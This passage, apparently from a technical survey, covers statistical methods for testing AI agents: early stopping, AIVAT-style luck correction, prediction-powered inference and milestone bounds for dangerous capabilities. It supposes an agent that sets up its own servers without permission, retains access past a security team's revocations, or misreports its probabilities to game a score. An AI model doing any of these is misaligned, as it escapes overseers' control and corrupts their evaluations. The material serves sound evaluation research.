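Someone or something also has to do the checking. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that assesses regulatory compliance in 12 steps of legal reasoning. Outcome feedback requires one verdict per case, while full step feedback requires 12 further judgements from an expert or another model.

Both theories concern harder problems than certification. Jia and colleagues want to use records from one agent to train a different one, but an evaluator can run the agent being certified and count its successes. Emadi wants to know which step caused a failure, while certification only requires knowing how often failures happen. A fault that is very hard to detect from outcomes also has little effect on the success rate. In the case that would take about 60,400 episodes to diagnose, the fault changes a 90% success rate by at most about 0.1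 percentage points. Several such faults might together do real damage, but it would then show up in the count of failed episodes. The large savings in episodes shown in the table therefore help a developer find and repair the faulty step, but they don't reduce the number of episodes needed to certify the agent's overall failure rate.

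## Replacing or correcting outcomes with predicted outcomes

If a program can predict from an agent's first 20 steps whether the run will succeed, a tester can stop the run there and record the prediction as its result. This saves the remaining steps, but every wrong prediction becomes an error in the score. The tester can instead finish the run, keep the real result, and use predictions to correct for some of the luck in it. Each run then takes as many steps as before, but the test may need fewer runs.

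Many tests already replace outcomes with a language model's judgments of the agent's work. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most either treat these judgments as true or correct them only by rules of thumb.

### Stopping runs early

Shi and colleagues designed EarlyEval to stop a run as soon as its result is predictable. It requires finished runs by other agents on the same benchmark.

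1. The tester cuts every recorded run into prefixes and labels each prefix with the run's final result.
2. The tester trains two classifiers on these prefixes, one to recognise coming success and the other coming failure. Both combine many small decision trees. Their inputs are measures of the agent's behaviour, such as the number and timing of its edits, tests and errors, along with the text of the commands and their output and, if the benchmark publishes a reference solution, the overlap with it.
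3. The tester rescales the classifiers' scores on runs kept aside for this purpose, so that a score of 95% means the prediction is right about 95% of the time.
4. When a new agent runs, both classifiers score the run after every step. The run stops as soon as either score reaches a threshold, such as 95%. If neither does, the run continues to its real end.

An observer who knew the right fix in the OpenHands run could have stopped it at step 23 and recorded the same result at about half the cost. But the classifiers work almost as well without the reference solution. Removing it reduced the saving on SWE-bench Verified from 26.0% to 24.7% of steps, whereas removing all the measures of behaviour reduced it to 16.4%.

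Shi and colleagues tested EarlyEval on more than 21,000 runs. They left out one agent at a time, trained the classifiers on the others, and scored the agent they had left out. On TerminalBench, which includes many combinations of the same models and scaffolds, they also removed either every run with that agent's model or every run with its scaffold. The third benchmark, Toolathlon, tests the use of many software tools.

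| Benchmark | Threshold | Steps saved | Correct predictions | Average change in an agent's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified | 95% | 26.0% | 95.0% | 1.1 points |
| Toolathlon | 90% | 23.0% | 96.6% | 0.9 points |
| TerminalBench, unseen model | 90% | 24.6% | 89.4% | 2.0 points |
| TerminalBench, unseen scaffold | 85% | 12.7% | 91.8% | 0.9 points |

The last three rows use the failure classifier alone, because the success classifier was often wrong on TerminalBench and almost never confident on Toolathlon. Lowering the threshold saves more steps but also distorts scores more. At 75%, EarlyEval saved 63.4% of the steps on SWE-bench Verified but changed the average agent's score by 4.1 points.

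EarlyEval shortens episodes but doesn't reduce how many are needed, so a certificate for a 0.1% failure rate still needs 2,995 results. At the 95% threshold, EarlyEval cut the tokens on SWE-bench Verified by about 30%, which would lower the price of that certificate from $4,300 to roughly $3,000.

For certification, EarlyEval's errors matter more than its price. On SWE-bench Verified, the success classifier stopped 20.4% of runs and was wrong about 6.1% of those, so about 1.2% of all runs were failures that EarlyEval recorded as successes. By the same calculation, about 0.5% of all runs were successes recorded as failures. These errors partly cancel in the average score, which rose by 0.8 points, but they don't cancel in a certificate. Recording failures as successes hides the failures that the test is meant to find. Successes recorded as failures alone amount to five times the failure rate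 that the tester wants to rule out. If the agent were more reliable, EarlyEval could hide fewer failures but could mislabel more successes.

EarlyEval may lower the scores of strong agents most. The three best agents on SWE-bench Verified all lost points, although the average agent gained. On TerminalBench, OpenHands with Claude Opus 4.5 lost 4.6 points when the classifiers had not been trained on runs by that model. A classifier trained mostly on weaker agents might predict failure in runs where a stronger agent would recover. Shi and colleagues recommend EarlyEval for comparing versions during development, because it preserved the ranking of agents almost perfectly, but they advise developers to complete every run for final scores.

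### Early stopping with an unfamiliar agent

*Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, 2026) examined whether classifiers of this design remain calibrated on agents they haven't seen. The audit used 4,989 SWE-bench Verified runs by ten models and compared how confident the classifiers were when they stopped a run with how often they were right.

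To compare two models fairly, Cao trained one pair of classifiers on the other eight models and applied it to both. After Cao adjusted for the two models' different success rates, their calibration errors typically differed by 1.8 percentage points for predictions of success and 3.9 for predictions of failure. Cao had decided beforehand that a typical difference of at least 5 points would indicate a widespread problem, so the audit didn't find one.

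The classifiers were much too confident in two cases. They predicted success for 235 GPT-5 mini runs with an average confidence of 97%, but only 78% of those runs succeeded. Their predictions of failure for Claude Opus 4.6 were overconfident by 11 points. Both errors persisted when Cao changed the training agents, the tasks and the threshold, as long as enough predictions remained to measure them. Cao couldn't tell from TerminalBench whether the errors occur elsewhere, because the classifiers predicted no successes for GPT-5 mini there and only 45 failures for Claude Opus 4.6.

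A third case is more relevant to certification, although Cao excluded it from the main analysis. The classifiers stopped 25 of Gemini 3 Pro's runs as failures, with an average confidence of 96%, but the data contained no failures by that model, so all 25 predictions were wrong. A perfect record on this benchmark is surprising and may come from faulty labels. Still, the less often an agent fails, the less reliable a prediction that it will fail becomes.

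Cao recommends checking the classifiers on each new agent before relying on them. This check requires completing some of the runs that the classifiers would have stopped, and the tester can also use the results of those runs to correct the score.

### Subtracting luck from a result

Suppose half the tasks in a large collection are easy and half are hard, and an agent solves 95% of the easy ones and 45% of the hard ones. Its true success rate is 70%. A tester draws 40 tasks at random, gets 24 easy ones, and sees 30 successes, or 75%. The tester knows that the average draw contains 20 easy tasks, so the agent was lucky. Easy tasks made up 60% of this draw instead of 50%, which should have raised the score by 0.10 × (95 − 45) = 5 points. Subtracting those points gives 70%.

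In general, let Y be the outcome and W another quantity that the tester observes in each episode, whose true average ω is known. Statisticians call W a control variate. The corrected outcome is

Y − c(W − ω),

where c is a constant. Because W − ω averages zero, the corrected outcome has the same average as Y for every fixed c. Its variance is

Var(Y) + c²Var(W) − 2c Cov(Y, W).

This is lowest at c = Cov(Y, W)/Var(W), which is 0.5 in the example. Putting that value into the formula leaves

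(1 − ρ²) Var(Y),

where ρ is the correlation between Y and W. The number of episodes needed for a given standard error falls by the same factor.

| Correlation ρ | Variance remaining | Saving in episodes | Episodes equivalent to 1,000 ordinary ones |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 75% | 1.33 times | 750 |
| 0.7 | 51% | 1.96 times | 510 |
| 0.9 | 19% | 5.3 times | 190 |
| 0.95 | 9.75% | 10.3 times | 98 |

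The saving is small until the correlation is high. In the example, ρ is 0.55, so knowing which tasks are easy saves about 30% of the episodes.

An agent's outcome forecasts could serve as W. For a calibrated forecast, ρ² equals the resolution divided by the uncertainty. For the agent in the earlier table of 100 episodes, this ratio is 0.0475/0.24, so its forecasts would remove 20% of the variance once recalibrated. Real agents often do worse. For example, GPT-5.5's confidence ratings on τ-bench improved on a constant forecast by only 4%.

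Correcting for luck also requires the average forecast over all the episodes that could have occurred, but the tester sees only the forecasts from the test episodes. In poker, the tester can calculate this average from the known probabilities of the cards. For other tasks, the tester can estimate it from a large pool of forecasts.

### A two-step example from poker

Poker researchers needed such corrections because luck dominates their results. In 2015, four professionals played 80,000 hands over seven days against the program Claudico. They won by a margin that professionals consider huge, but the result was only borderline statistically significant (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2017, *AIVAT*).

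Their correction builds on MIVAT, which White and Bowling introduced in 2009. Both use a value function, a rule that estimates how many chips a player will win from each situation. At every random event, the method calculates the average value over everything that could have happened, subtracts the value of what did happen, and adds the difference to the player's result. This lowers the result after a lucky event and raises it after an unlucky one.

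In the first step of a two-step game, the dealer gives the agent a strong or a weak card, each with probability 50%. The value function estimates that the strong card is worth +6 chips and the weak one −4, which average +1. The correction is this average minus the card's estimated value, which is 1 − 6 = −5 for a strong card and 1 − (−4) = +5 for a weak one. MIVAT makes no further correction because it corrects only for events outside the players' control.

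Second, the agent chooses randomly between betting and checking so that its opponent can't infer its cards. With a strong card, it bets 75% of the time. The value function estimates +8 for betting and 0 for checking, a weighted average of +6, so the corrections are −2 for betting and +6 for checking. With a weak card, it bets 25% of the time. The estimates are −7 for betting and −3 for checking, a weighted average of −4, so the corrections are +3 and −1. AIVAT (action-informed value assessment tool) adds these corrections for the agent's own random choices.

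| Card and action | Probability | Chips won | MIVAT | AIVAT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong, bet | 37.5% | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Strong, check | 12.5% | 1 | −4 | 2 |
| Weak, bet | 12.5% | −6 | −1 | 2 |
| Weak, check | 37.5% | −3 | 2 | 1 |
| Average | | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Standard deviation | | 6.4 | 3.0 | 0.9 |

The value function in this example wrongly implies that the agent wins 1 chip per hand on average, when it really wins 2. All three columns still average 2, because each correction averages zero whatever numbers the value function contains. At the deal, for instance, corrections of −5 and +5 are equally likely. A worse value function would remove less of the variance, and a very bad one would increase it, but neither would change the average.

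For the same reason, an agent can raise its expected estimate only by winning more chips on average. If it knows the value function and changes its strategy to collect favourable corrections, the evaluator calculates the corrections from the new strategy's probabilities, so they still average zero.

This protection depends on the evaluator knowing the agent's true probabilities. If the agent claimed to bet 25% of its weak cards but really bet all of them, it would receive the correction of +3 every time. Its true winnings would fall from 2 chips per hand to 0.875, but its estimated winnings would rise to 2.375.

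AIVAT also averages over the private cards that the agent could have held. The opponent can't see those cards and would have acted the same way, so one played hand provides information about many possible hands.

Burch and colleagues tested the methods on a million hands of no-limit Texas hold'em, in which players may bet any amount up to all their chips. The standard deviation per hand was 25.96 chips without a correction, 21.29 with MIVAT and 8.10 with AIVAT. AIVAT therefore needs about a tenth as many hands for the same precision, as would a control variate with a correlation of 0.95. Their value function came from a greatly simplified version of the game that didn't distinguish between most card situations. In Leduc hold'em, a tiny variant for which they could compute almost exact values, AIVAT reduced the standard deviation by 99.8%.

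### Pluribus and the choice of value function

In its best-known use, AIVAT turned a measured loss into an estimated win. In 2019, the poker program Pluribus played 10,000 hands at tables with five professionals. Counting chips, it lost 70 thousandths of a big blind per hand (the big blind is the larger of two compulsory bets), with a standard error of 88. After correction with AIVAT, the result was a win of 48, with a standard error of 25. The two results are compatible, because the chip count is too imprecise to rule out a win of 48. If Pluribus had been only as good as its opponents, luck would have produced a corrected result this high about 3% of the time.

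Subtracting luck from a player's results can turn a loss into a win, so someone could get the result they want by choosing what counts as luck. Kim and Sandholm (2026) demonstrated this on the Pluribus hands in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*. They gave every situation in the data its own adjustable value and tuned the values to make a chosen player's win or loss as statistically significant as possible. For each of the 14 players, including Pluribus, they produced apparent evidence both that the player had won and that the player had lost. The nominal p-value was below 10⁻⁶² in all 28 cases.

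The proof that the correction is unbiased doesn't cover this case. Corrections average zero over all the hands that the dealer could have dealt, but not necessarily over the hands in one particular record. In the two-step game, suppose 100 hands contained 52 strong cards and 48 weak ones. An evaluator who knew this could value a strong card at −1,000 and a weak one at +1,000. Each strong card would then add 1,000 chips to the agent's result and each weak one would subtract as many, raising the average by 40 chips per hand. This would also produce a very large variance, which an auditor would notice. But with thousands of adjustable values, an evaluator can shift the average and shrink the variance at the same time.

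An evaluator can do this unintentionally. When Kim and Sandholm minimized the variance in the recorded hands, a reasonable-sounding aim, every player appeared to win more than two big blinds per hand. Poker players regard a tenth of a big blind per hand as immense, and the players can't all have won, because one player's gain is another's loss. Kim and Sandholm's remedy is to settle on the value function before looking at the evaluation data. They know of no published use of AIVAT that broke this rule, and they regard the original Pluribus result as correct.

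Kim and Sandholm also propose giving less weight to hands where the value function is uncertain. This cut the standard error of their estimate from 99 to 75, equivalent to needing 43% fewer hands. However, their unweighted estimate was less precise than simply counting chips, which had a standard error of 88. Compared with counting chips, the weighted estimate needed about 27% fewer hands. Weighting can also introduce bias if the weights are correlated with the results. Kim and Sandholm estimated this bias at 3 for their main model, but at 80 for two simpler ones, about as large as the standard error. A certificate would have to allow for that bias, so the simple average is safer.

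### From poker to other work by language models

*PokerSkill* (2026) already uses these methods to evaluate language models that play poker. Each model plays against a program whose strategy is known, so the evaluator can correct for the cards and the program's choices without knowing the model's probabilities. A corrected score from 5,000 hands is as precise as an uncorrected score from about 150,000. At $70 to $300 per 1,000 hands, testing one model costs $350 to $1,500 instead of at least $10,500.

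In *AV-AIVAT*, Li, Chen and Huang (2026) analysed 71,439 such hands played by 15 combinations of model and setup. They relaxed the rule that the value function must never change, letting it learn from earlier hands in the same test. It must be final before the next hand begins, so that no hand can influence its own correction. They also used intervals designed to remain valid whenever the tester stops. AIVAT reduced the variance by a median factor of 54, and tests aiming for a precision of one big blind per hand stopped 74 times sooner.

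The factor of 74 comes from an interval that is only approximately valid. In short tests, it should have missed the true value at most 5% of the time, but with AIVAT's corrected results it missed about 12% of the time. Certificates need guarantees, so the more relevant figure is the saving with an interval whose guarantee is exact, which was only a factor of 1.37. An exact guarantee has to allow for the largest possible result, even if nothing like it has occurred. A player can win or lose up to 200 big blinds in one hand, so the interval needs at least about 2,950 hands to reach a precision of one big blind, however small the variance. Even the 1.37 assumes that corrected results stay within the same limit, which Li, Chen and Huang could prove only for uncorrected results.

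Most agents work in settings where nobody knows how likely a web page is to time out or what a search engine will return. But a tester does know the probabilities of any random choices built into the test, such as which simulated customer the agent meets or which tool is made to fail. Correcting for those choices works the same way as correcting for cards.

Another known source of luck is the model itself, which usually draws each message at random from many possible ones. A tester can't list them all, but can sample ten alternatives at the same point in a run without carrying any of them out. Suppose a success classifier like EarlyEval's gives the message the agent actually sent an 85% chance of success and the alternatives an average of 70%. The tester would subtract 15 points from the outcome. The actual message and the alternatives come from the same distribution, so this correction also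 averages zero, however poor the classifier is, as long as the tester settled on it beforehand.

This would extend AIVAT beyond the card games in which its inventors tested it. The saving might be small, because the classifier would have to distinguish good next steps from bad ones within the same task, whereas the agents that Hathidara trained mostly learned to distinguish easy tasks from hard ones. The ten alternatives also cost money at every step the tester corrects.

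### Prediction-powered inference

Predictions that only distinguish easy tasks from hard ones are still useful if the tester has many tasks and can afford to run only a few. The method for this case is called prediction-powered inference. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) cites a 2023 article in *Science* by Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues as its origin. The tester collects a cheap forecast for every task in a large pool, runs a random sample of the tasks, and calculates

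average forecast in the pool + average of (outcome − forecast) in the sample.

The second term measures the forecasts' error and removes it from the first, so if the sample is random, the estimate is unbiased even when the forecasts are very inaccurate.

Suppose the pool contains 10,000 tasks. Before starting any work, the agent forecasts a 95% chance of success on 8,000 of them and 60% on the other 2,000, an average of 88%. The tester then runs 200 tasks drawn at random.

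| Forecast | Tasks in the pool | Tasks run | Successes | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 8,000 | 170 | 153 | 90% |
| 60% | 2,000 | 30 | 6 | 20% |
| All | 10,000 | 200 | 159 | 79.5% |

The forecasts for the 200 tasks average 89.75%, which is 10.25 points above the actual success rate of 79.5%. Subtracting those 10.25 points from 88% gives an estimate of 77.75%. Its standard error is 2.4 points, compared with 2.9 for the plain success rate, so the estimate is as precise as a plain success rate from about 280 runs.

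The tester can improve the estimate further because the forecasts, besides being too high, differ too little between the two groups. They differ by 35 points, while the success rates differ by 70, so the control-variate formula gives c = 2. The sample's average forecast was 1.75 points above the pool's, so the tester subtracts 3.5 points from 79.5% and gets 76%. Weighting the two success rates by the sizes of the groups in the pool gives the same result. The standard error falls to about 2.3 points, which makes the estimate from 200 runs as precise as a plain average of about 320. Estimating c from the same runs introduces a small bias, which disappears as the sample grows.

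This method also eases the shortage of tasks. All 10,000 tasks need a description and a starting state, because the agent must read both to make a forecast. But only the 200 tasks in the sample need a way of checking the result, which often takes the most work when writing a task.

Researchers have mostly used such corrections to reduce the number of human judgements or test questions needed. In *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (2025), a language model compares every pair of answers, and people compare only a random sample. The share of human judgements saved is ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the model's judgements and the human ones.

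Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, predict a new model's answers from those of earlier models. They took 4,400 models from a public leaderboard, learned from the older half which questions models tend to get right or wrong together, and evaluated the newer half. Their method updates its predictions after each answer and favours questions whose results are uncertain. If one question is twice as likely to be chosen as another, its prediction error gets half the weight, which keeps the estimate unbiased.

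On MMLU-Pro, a test with about 12,000 questions, 1,500 questions chosen this way were as informative as about 7,500 chosen at random. The intervals contained the true score close to 95% of the time, as intended. On a different test with no earlier results to learn from, the method reduced the number of questions needed by a factor of 1.32 at best. Wu and colleagues describe agent benchmarks as natural targets for the method but didn't run any, because that would have needed much more infrastructure at this scale. Their method estimates a model's score on one fixed set of questions, so a developer who wants to certify an agent for new tasks would also have to account for the uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

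The same correction could make early stopping unbiased. Suppose EarlyEval chooses which runs to stop as before, but the tester lets a random half of them continue to the end and counts each prediction error found in those runs twice. On SWE-bench Verified, this would halve the saving in steps from 26% to 13%. It would also raise the variance by about 8% for an agent that solves 65% of the tasks, so the tester would need about 8% more runs. The net saving would be only about 6% of steps, so most of EarlyEval's original saving depends on leaving its prediction errors uncorrected.

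### Forecasts and rare failures

Prediction-powered inference works best when successes and failures are both common. Suppose an agent forecasts a 100% chance of success on all 10,000 tasks, and the tester runs 100 of them, which all succeed. Every forecast error is zero, so the method estimates a success rate of 100% with a standard error of zero. But the zero-failure bound for the same 100 runs allows a failure rate of up to 3%. The forecasts have added no information, and the standard error is wrong because the usual formula needs a sample with some prediction errors.

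Exact intervals avoid this mistake but can be very wide. Wu and colleagues calculated a simple one for 1,200 questions that extended 1.57 on either side of the estimate, although a success rate can only lie between 0 and 1. They expect that narrower exact intervals are possible but didn't develop any.

Forecasts are more useful if they identify the tasks where the agent might fail. Suppose the agent forecasts a 10% chance of failure on 1% of the tasks and no chance on the rest, and these forecasts are right. The overall failure rate is then 0.1%. With a random sample, the forecasts remove only about 10% of the variance, because most runs succeed even in the risky group. A tester who sampled only the risky tasks could measure their failure rate with about a hundredth of the runs, but would be relying on the agent's forecast that the other 99% of tasks are safe. Showing independently that the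 agent fails on fewer than 0.1% of those tasks would still take 2,995 runs without a failure.

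## Bounding rare success by testing stages separately

Before releasing a model, developers may want to show that it would almost never complete a dangerous task, such as setting up its own servers without permission. The zero-failure bound works here with success and failure swapped, so ruling out a success rate of 0.1% by running the whole task still takes 2,995 attempts, all unsuccessful. Testing each stage separately can give a much stronger bound from a few dozen attempts, because the model has to get through every stage to succeed.

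### The milestone method

*Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong et al., 2024) introduced this approach. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale et al., 2024) describes the procedure.

1. The evaluator divides the task into milestones that the agent must pass in a fixed order.
2. For each milestone, the evaluator prepares the state the agent would be in if it had passed all the earlier ones, for example by using a solution that a person wrote.
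3. The agent attempts the milestone several times from that state, and the evaluator records the share of successes.
4. The evaluator multiplies these shares to estimate the chance of completing the whole task.

One of the original tasks had four milestones, and two Gemini 1.0 models each failed all ten unguided attempts at every milestone. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues worked out what such a record can support. If the milestones have success probabilities p₁ to p₄, the chance of seeing 40 failures is

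(1 − p₁)¹⁰ × (1 − p₂)¹⁰ × (1 − p₃)¹⁰ × (1 − p₄)¹⁰.

At 97.5% confidence, an evaluator keeps every combination for which this chance is at least 2.5% and finds the one with the largest product p₁p₂p₃p₄. The product is largest when all four probabilities are equal, which gives (1 − p)⁴⁰ = 0.025 and p = 8.8%. The agent would then complete the whole task with probability 0.088⁴, or about 1 in 16,600.

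If the agent had instead failed 40 complete attempts, the same equation would give an upper bound of 8.8% on its success rate. Lowering that bound to 1 in 16,600 would take about 61,000 failed attempts.

Much of the gain comes from analyzing the four milestones together. Ten failures at one milestone give an upper bound of 31% on its success probability, and multiplying four such bounds gives 1 in 110. This product is looser than necessary because it allows for bad luck at all four milestones at once, which is very unlikely.

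Phuong and colleagues themselves reported a bound of just under 1 in 2,700, using a Bayesian calculation that starts by treating every success probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Their figure depends on that starting assumption, whereas the 1 in 16,600 figure comes from a procedure that limits how often its bounds are wrong. Both figures assume that the evaluator can multiply the stages' success probabilities.

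### Rare success and rare failure

Suppose the agent had passed all 40 milestone attempts and the developer wanted to show that it rarely fails. The table compares the two claims at 97.5% confidence.

| Claim | 40 complete attempts | 10 attempts at each of 4 milestones |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success rate, if every attempt failed | below 8.8% | below 0.006% |
| Failure rate, if every attempt succeeded | below 8.8% | below 31% |

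Testing stages separately is a poor way to bound the failure rate because one faulty stage is usually enough to make an episode fail. Ten clean attempts at each stage therefore provide only as much evidence as ten clean episodes, so a developer certifying reliability gains nothing from dividing the task unless some stages need less testing than others.

### Splitting and subset simulation

Scientists have estimated the probabilities of rare events in stages since the 1950s. *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm* (2015) describes one such method, multilevel splitting, which estimates a tiny probability as a product of larger ones.

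An evaluator could test an agent's stages separately by running a task 1,000 times and saving the state of each run that reaches the first checkpoint. If 50 runs get there, the evaluator continues each of them 20 times, for another 1,000 runs. If 40 of these reach the second checkpoint, the evaluator continues each of them 25 times, and perhaps 30 runs complete the task. The estimated success rate is 5% × 4% × 3%, or 0.006%. At that rate, complete runs from the start would succeed about once in 16,700 attempts.

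Højmark and colleagues prove that dividing a task into necessary milestones never increases the variance of the estimate. With N attempts at each stage, the variance relative to the squared success rate is approximately

[(1/p₁ − 1) + (1/p₂ − 1) + …]/N,

compared with (1/p − 1)/N for N complete attempts, where p is the product of the stage probabilities. An agent that passes each of four stages 10% of the time completes the task once in 10,000 attempts. Estimating that rate with a standard error of 30% of its value takes about 111,000 complete attempts, or about 1,600 attempts at single stages.

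Reliability engineers use a related method called subset simulation, which makes small random changes to copies of the successful samples so that the copies differ. An agent doesn't need these changes because it draws its messages at random, so two runs from the same saved state soon diverge.

The choice of checkpoints strongly affects how much splitting saves. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) applied a form of splitting to language models as they write, in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. Their algorithm pauses many partial responses at intervals and groups similar ones. It copies responses in sparse groups, drops some in crowded groups, and adjusts the weights so that each group keeps its total probability. The estimate is unbiased however the responses are grouped, just as AIVAT is unbiased even with a poor value function.

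In one test, a small model continued a children's story in a toxic way about once in 80,000 attempts. The algorithm was 2.16 times as efficient as plain sampling when it grouped responses first by the model's internal activations and later by a toxicity score. It was 0.38 times as efficient with the toxicity score alone and 0.18 times with random groups. A story may open harmlessly even if it ends toxically, so an early toxicity score is a poor predictor of the ending. Even with the best grouping, the standard deviation of repeated estimates was larger than the probability being estimated.

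Researchers had found similar limits in other fields. Glasserman, Heidelberger and colleagues show in *A large deviations perspective on the efficiency of multilevel splitting* that the checkpoints used in splitting should follow the most likely path to the rare event, and that even then splitting often falls short of the best possible efficiency.

The ideal score for a partial run would be its chance of ending in the event. But Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, point out that before the first word, this chance is the probability the evaluator wants to estimate. They avoid checkpoints by training an altered copy of the model that produces the event more often, then correcting for the alteration. When the event was the appearance of particular tokens (words or parts of words), with a probability below one in ten million, their method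 was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting the training. The models were small, and the estimates could still be off by a factor of about 16. The method also requires access to the model's weights, which outside evaluators often lack.

### Milestone estimates compared with complete runs

Højmark and colleagues tested the milestone method on ten tasks in which each stage depends on the result of the one before. In one, the agent follows a trail of text files, each containing a puzzle that leads to the next. GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 Turbo made 100 complete attempts at each task and 100 attempts at each milestone. For later milestones, the researchers started the agent from states it had reached in its own successful attempts, as in splitting.

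Strict grading of the complete attempts required the right answer at every milestone, in the right order. A second method graded the same attempts on the final answer alone. The table shows six of the ten tasks.

| Task | Milestone estimate | Upper end of its interval | Measured, strict grading | Measured, final answer only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Modify a script twice | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 3% |
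| Running time to the Moon | 17.6% | 23.2% | 20% | 25% |
| Secret Santa puzzle | 31.7% | 39.8% | 38% | 48% |
| Trail of text files | 39.2% | 47.7% | 46% | 79% |
| Volume of freon | 55.6% | 64.9% | 58% | 91% |
| Repeated doubling | 95.2% | 96.6% | 96% | 96% |

With strict grading, the measured rate fell inside the 97.5% interval on nine of the ten tasks. When only the final answer counted, the measured rate was above the interval on seven. On two of those seven, it was above by less than two percentage points, which could easily be chance with 100 attempts. But the gap was 26 points for the freon task and 31 points for the trail of text files.

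The estimates were too low because agents succeeded in ways that the milestones didn't allow for. On the trail of text files, 79 attempts ended with the right answer, but only 46 of them had submitted every intermediate answer correctly. Højmark and colleagues chose tasks with a natural order, which favours the method. They expect larger errors on tasks such as debugging a large codebase, where an agent can fix the faults in many orders.

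This bias is especially harmful in tests of dangerous abilities, where underestimating success means underestimating the danger. The experiment provides less evidence about very rare success, for which Phuong and colleagues designed the method, because agents solved nine of the ten tasks at least a quarter of the time when only the final answer counted. On the remaining task, the script, the milestone estimate was 30 times too low.

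### Why the expert best-of-N weighting fails

If an agent never passes some milestone, the estimated success rate is zero, which reveals nothing about how close the agent came. Phuong and colleagues therefore proposed a second method, expert best-of-N. At each step, the model writes N possible continuations, and the evaluator sorts them from most to least probable. An expert then picks the first one that seems to make progress. Picking the continuation in position i multiplies the estimated success rate by

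1/(i(i + 1)),

so the first position counts as 1/2, the second as 1/6 and the third as 1/12. These factors add up to 1 over all positions, so they form a probability distribution, but it isn't the agent's own.

The expert steers the agent towards success, and importance sampling is the standard way to correct for this. An evaluator samples from a distribution q in which the event is more common, then multiplies each result by p/q, its probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under q. Wu and Hilton (2024) use this correction in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* to estimate output probabilities as low as one in a billion for small models.

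If 90% of the possible continuations at a step make progress and the expert always chooses one of those, the correct factor is 0.9, but expert best-of-N gives at most 0.5. If the order of the continuations is unrelated to their quality, it gives 0.47 on average. Over ten such steps, the true success rate would be 35%, but the method would estimate about 0.05%. The method is much more accurate on hard steps. When only 10% of continuations make progress, its average factor is 0.083, close to the correct 0.1. But most long tasks include many easy steps, and each at least halves the estimate.

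Højmark and colleagues found that the method underestimated the success rate on all ten tasks. In the doubling task, the agent submits the number 1 and then repeatedly doubles its last answer. The agent succeeded 96% of the time, but the method estimated 0.4%, which is about (1/2)^8.

Converting the scores to probabilities with a different formula can't fix this. Adding a trivial step, such as printing "hello world", to an easy task halves its score but hardly changes its success rate. With enough trivial steps, an easy task gets the same score as a hard one, and no formula can turn one score into two different success rates.

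### What a failed attempt erases

A correct bound on one trial is not enough if the agent can keep trying. At 1 in 16,600 per trial, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 independent trials is 5.8%. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues study repeated attempts like these and show that the risk depends heavily on what the agent loses when it fails.

Under full reset, any failure sends the agent back to the beginning. This might happen if a security team notices each failure and revokes all the access the agent has gained. Under full retention, the agent keeps every milestone it has passed after a failure and loses only that attempt.

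Let k be the number of milestones, p the success probability at each, and B the number of attempts, where one attempt is a single try at a single milestone. Under full reset, the agent needs k successes in a row. Such a run can end at B − k + 1 different attempts, so the chance of completing the task is at most

(B − k + 1) × pᵏ.

Under full retention, the agent needs any k successes among the B attempts, and when Bp is small the chance is approximately

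(Bp)ᵏ/k!.

With four milestones, a 1% chance of success at each, and 100 attempts per campaign, the agent completes the task in about one in a million campaigns under full reset and in 1.8% of campaigns under full retention.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues applied this to the record of ten failures at each of four milestones. They asked how many attempts the agent could make while its chance of completing the task stayed below 1%, at 97.5% confidence. Under full reset, each possible run of four successes has a probability of at most 1 in 16,600. The total stays below 1% for up to 166 such runs, the number possible in 169 attempts. A computer-assisted proof that calculates the risk more exactly raises the limit to 185 attempts. Under full retention, the limit from the same record is only 10 attempts.

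The table shows how the limits change with the amount of evidence. The figures for full reset come from the simpler formula.

| Milestones | Failures observed at each | Attempts covered, full reset | Attempts covered, full retention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 5 | 15 | 6 |
| 4 | 10 | 169 | 10 |
| 4 | 20 | 2,427 | 19 |
| 4 | 40 | 37,061 | 37 |
| 6 | 10 | 222,455 | 31 |

With four milestones, doubling the number of observed failures from 10 to 20 multiplies the limit by about 14 under full reset but only by about 2 under full retention. The difference grows with the length of the campaign. To keep the risk below 1 in 10,000 over a million attempts at a task with four milestones, an evaluator must observe about 1,200 failures under full reset and about 16 million under full retention.

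Many real tasks lie between the two extremes because the agent can save its progress at some milestones. An agent that keeps its files, passwords and notes after a failure is closer to full retention. Unless the evaluator can show that failures erase progress, it is safest to treat the Gemini record as covering 10 attempts.

### The transport assumption and hidden causes

Both limits also depend on what Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the transport assumption. Whatever has happened before, an agent in deployment must be no more likely to pass the next milestone than it was when tested from the prepared state. The milestone tests don't check this, because they start the agent from prepared states rather than from states it reached by itself.

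The assumption can fail. An agent that has passed three milestones on its own may have learned something that helps with the fourth, and a state prepared by a person would not include that knowledge. The agent may also improve with each attempt. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) describes the same problem in multi-stage reasoning, where a bound averaged over separately chosen inputs may not hold for the inputs that earlier stages produce.

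Testing stages separately is least reliable when a hidden cause affects all of them. For example, an agent might decide in its first message whether a task is acceptable, then either complete every milestone or refuse them all. If it accepts 8.8% of the time, testing four milestones in separate sessions will give a success rate of about 8.8% for each. Multiplying these rates gives an estimated overall success rate of 1 in 16,600, but the agent completes the task 8.8% of the time. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give a two-milestone version of this example to show that matching the average success rate at each milestone isn't enough, because the transport assumption must hold for every possible history.

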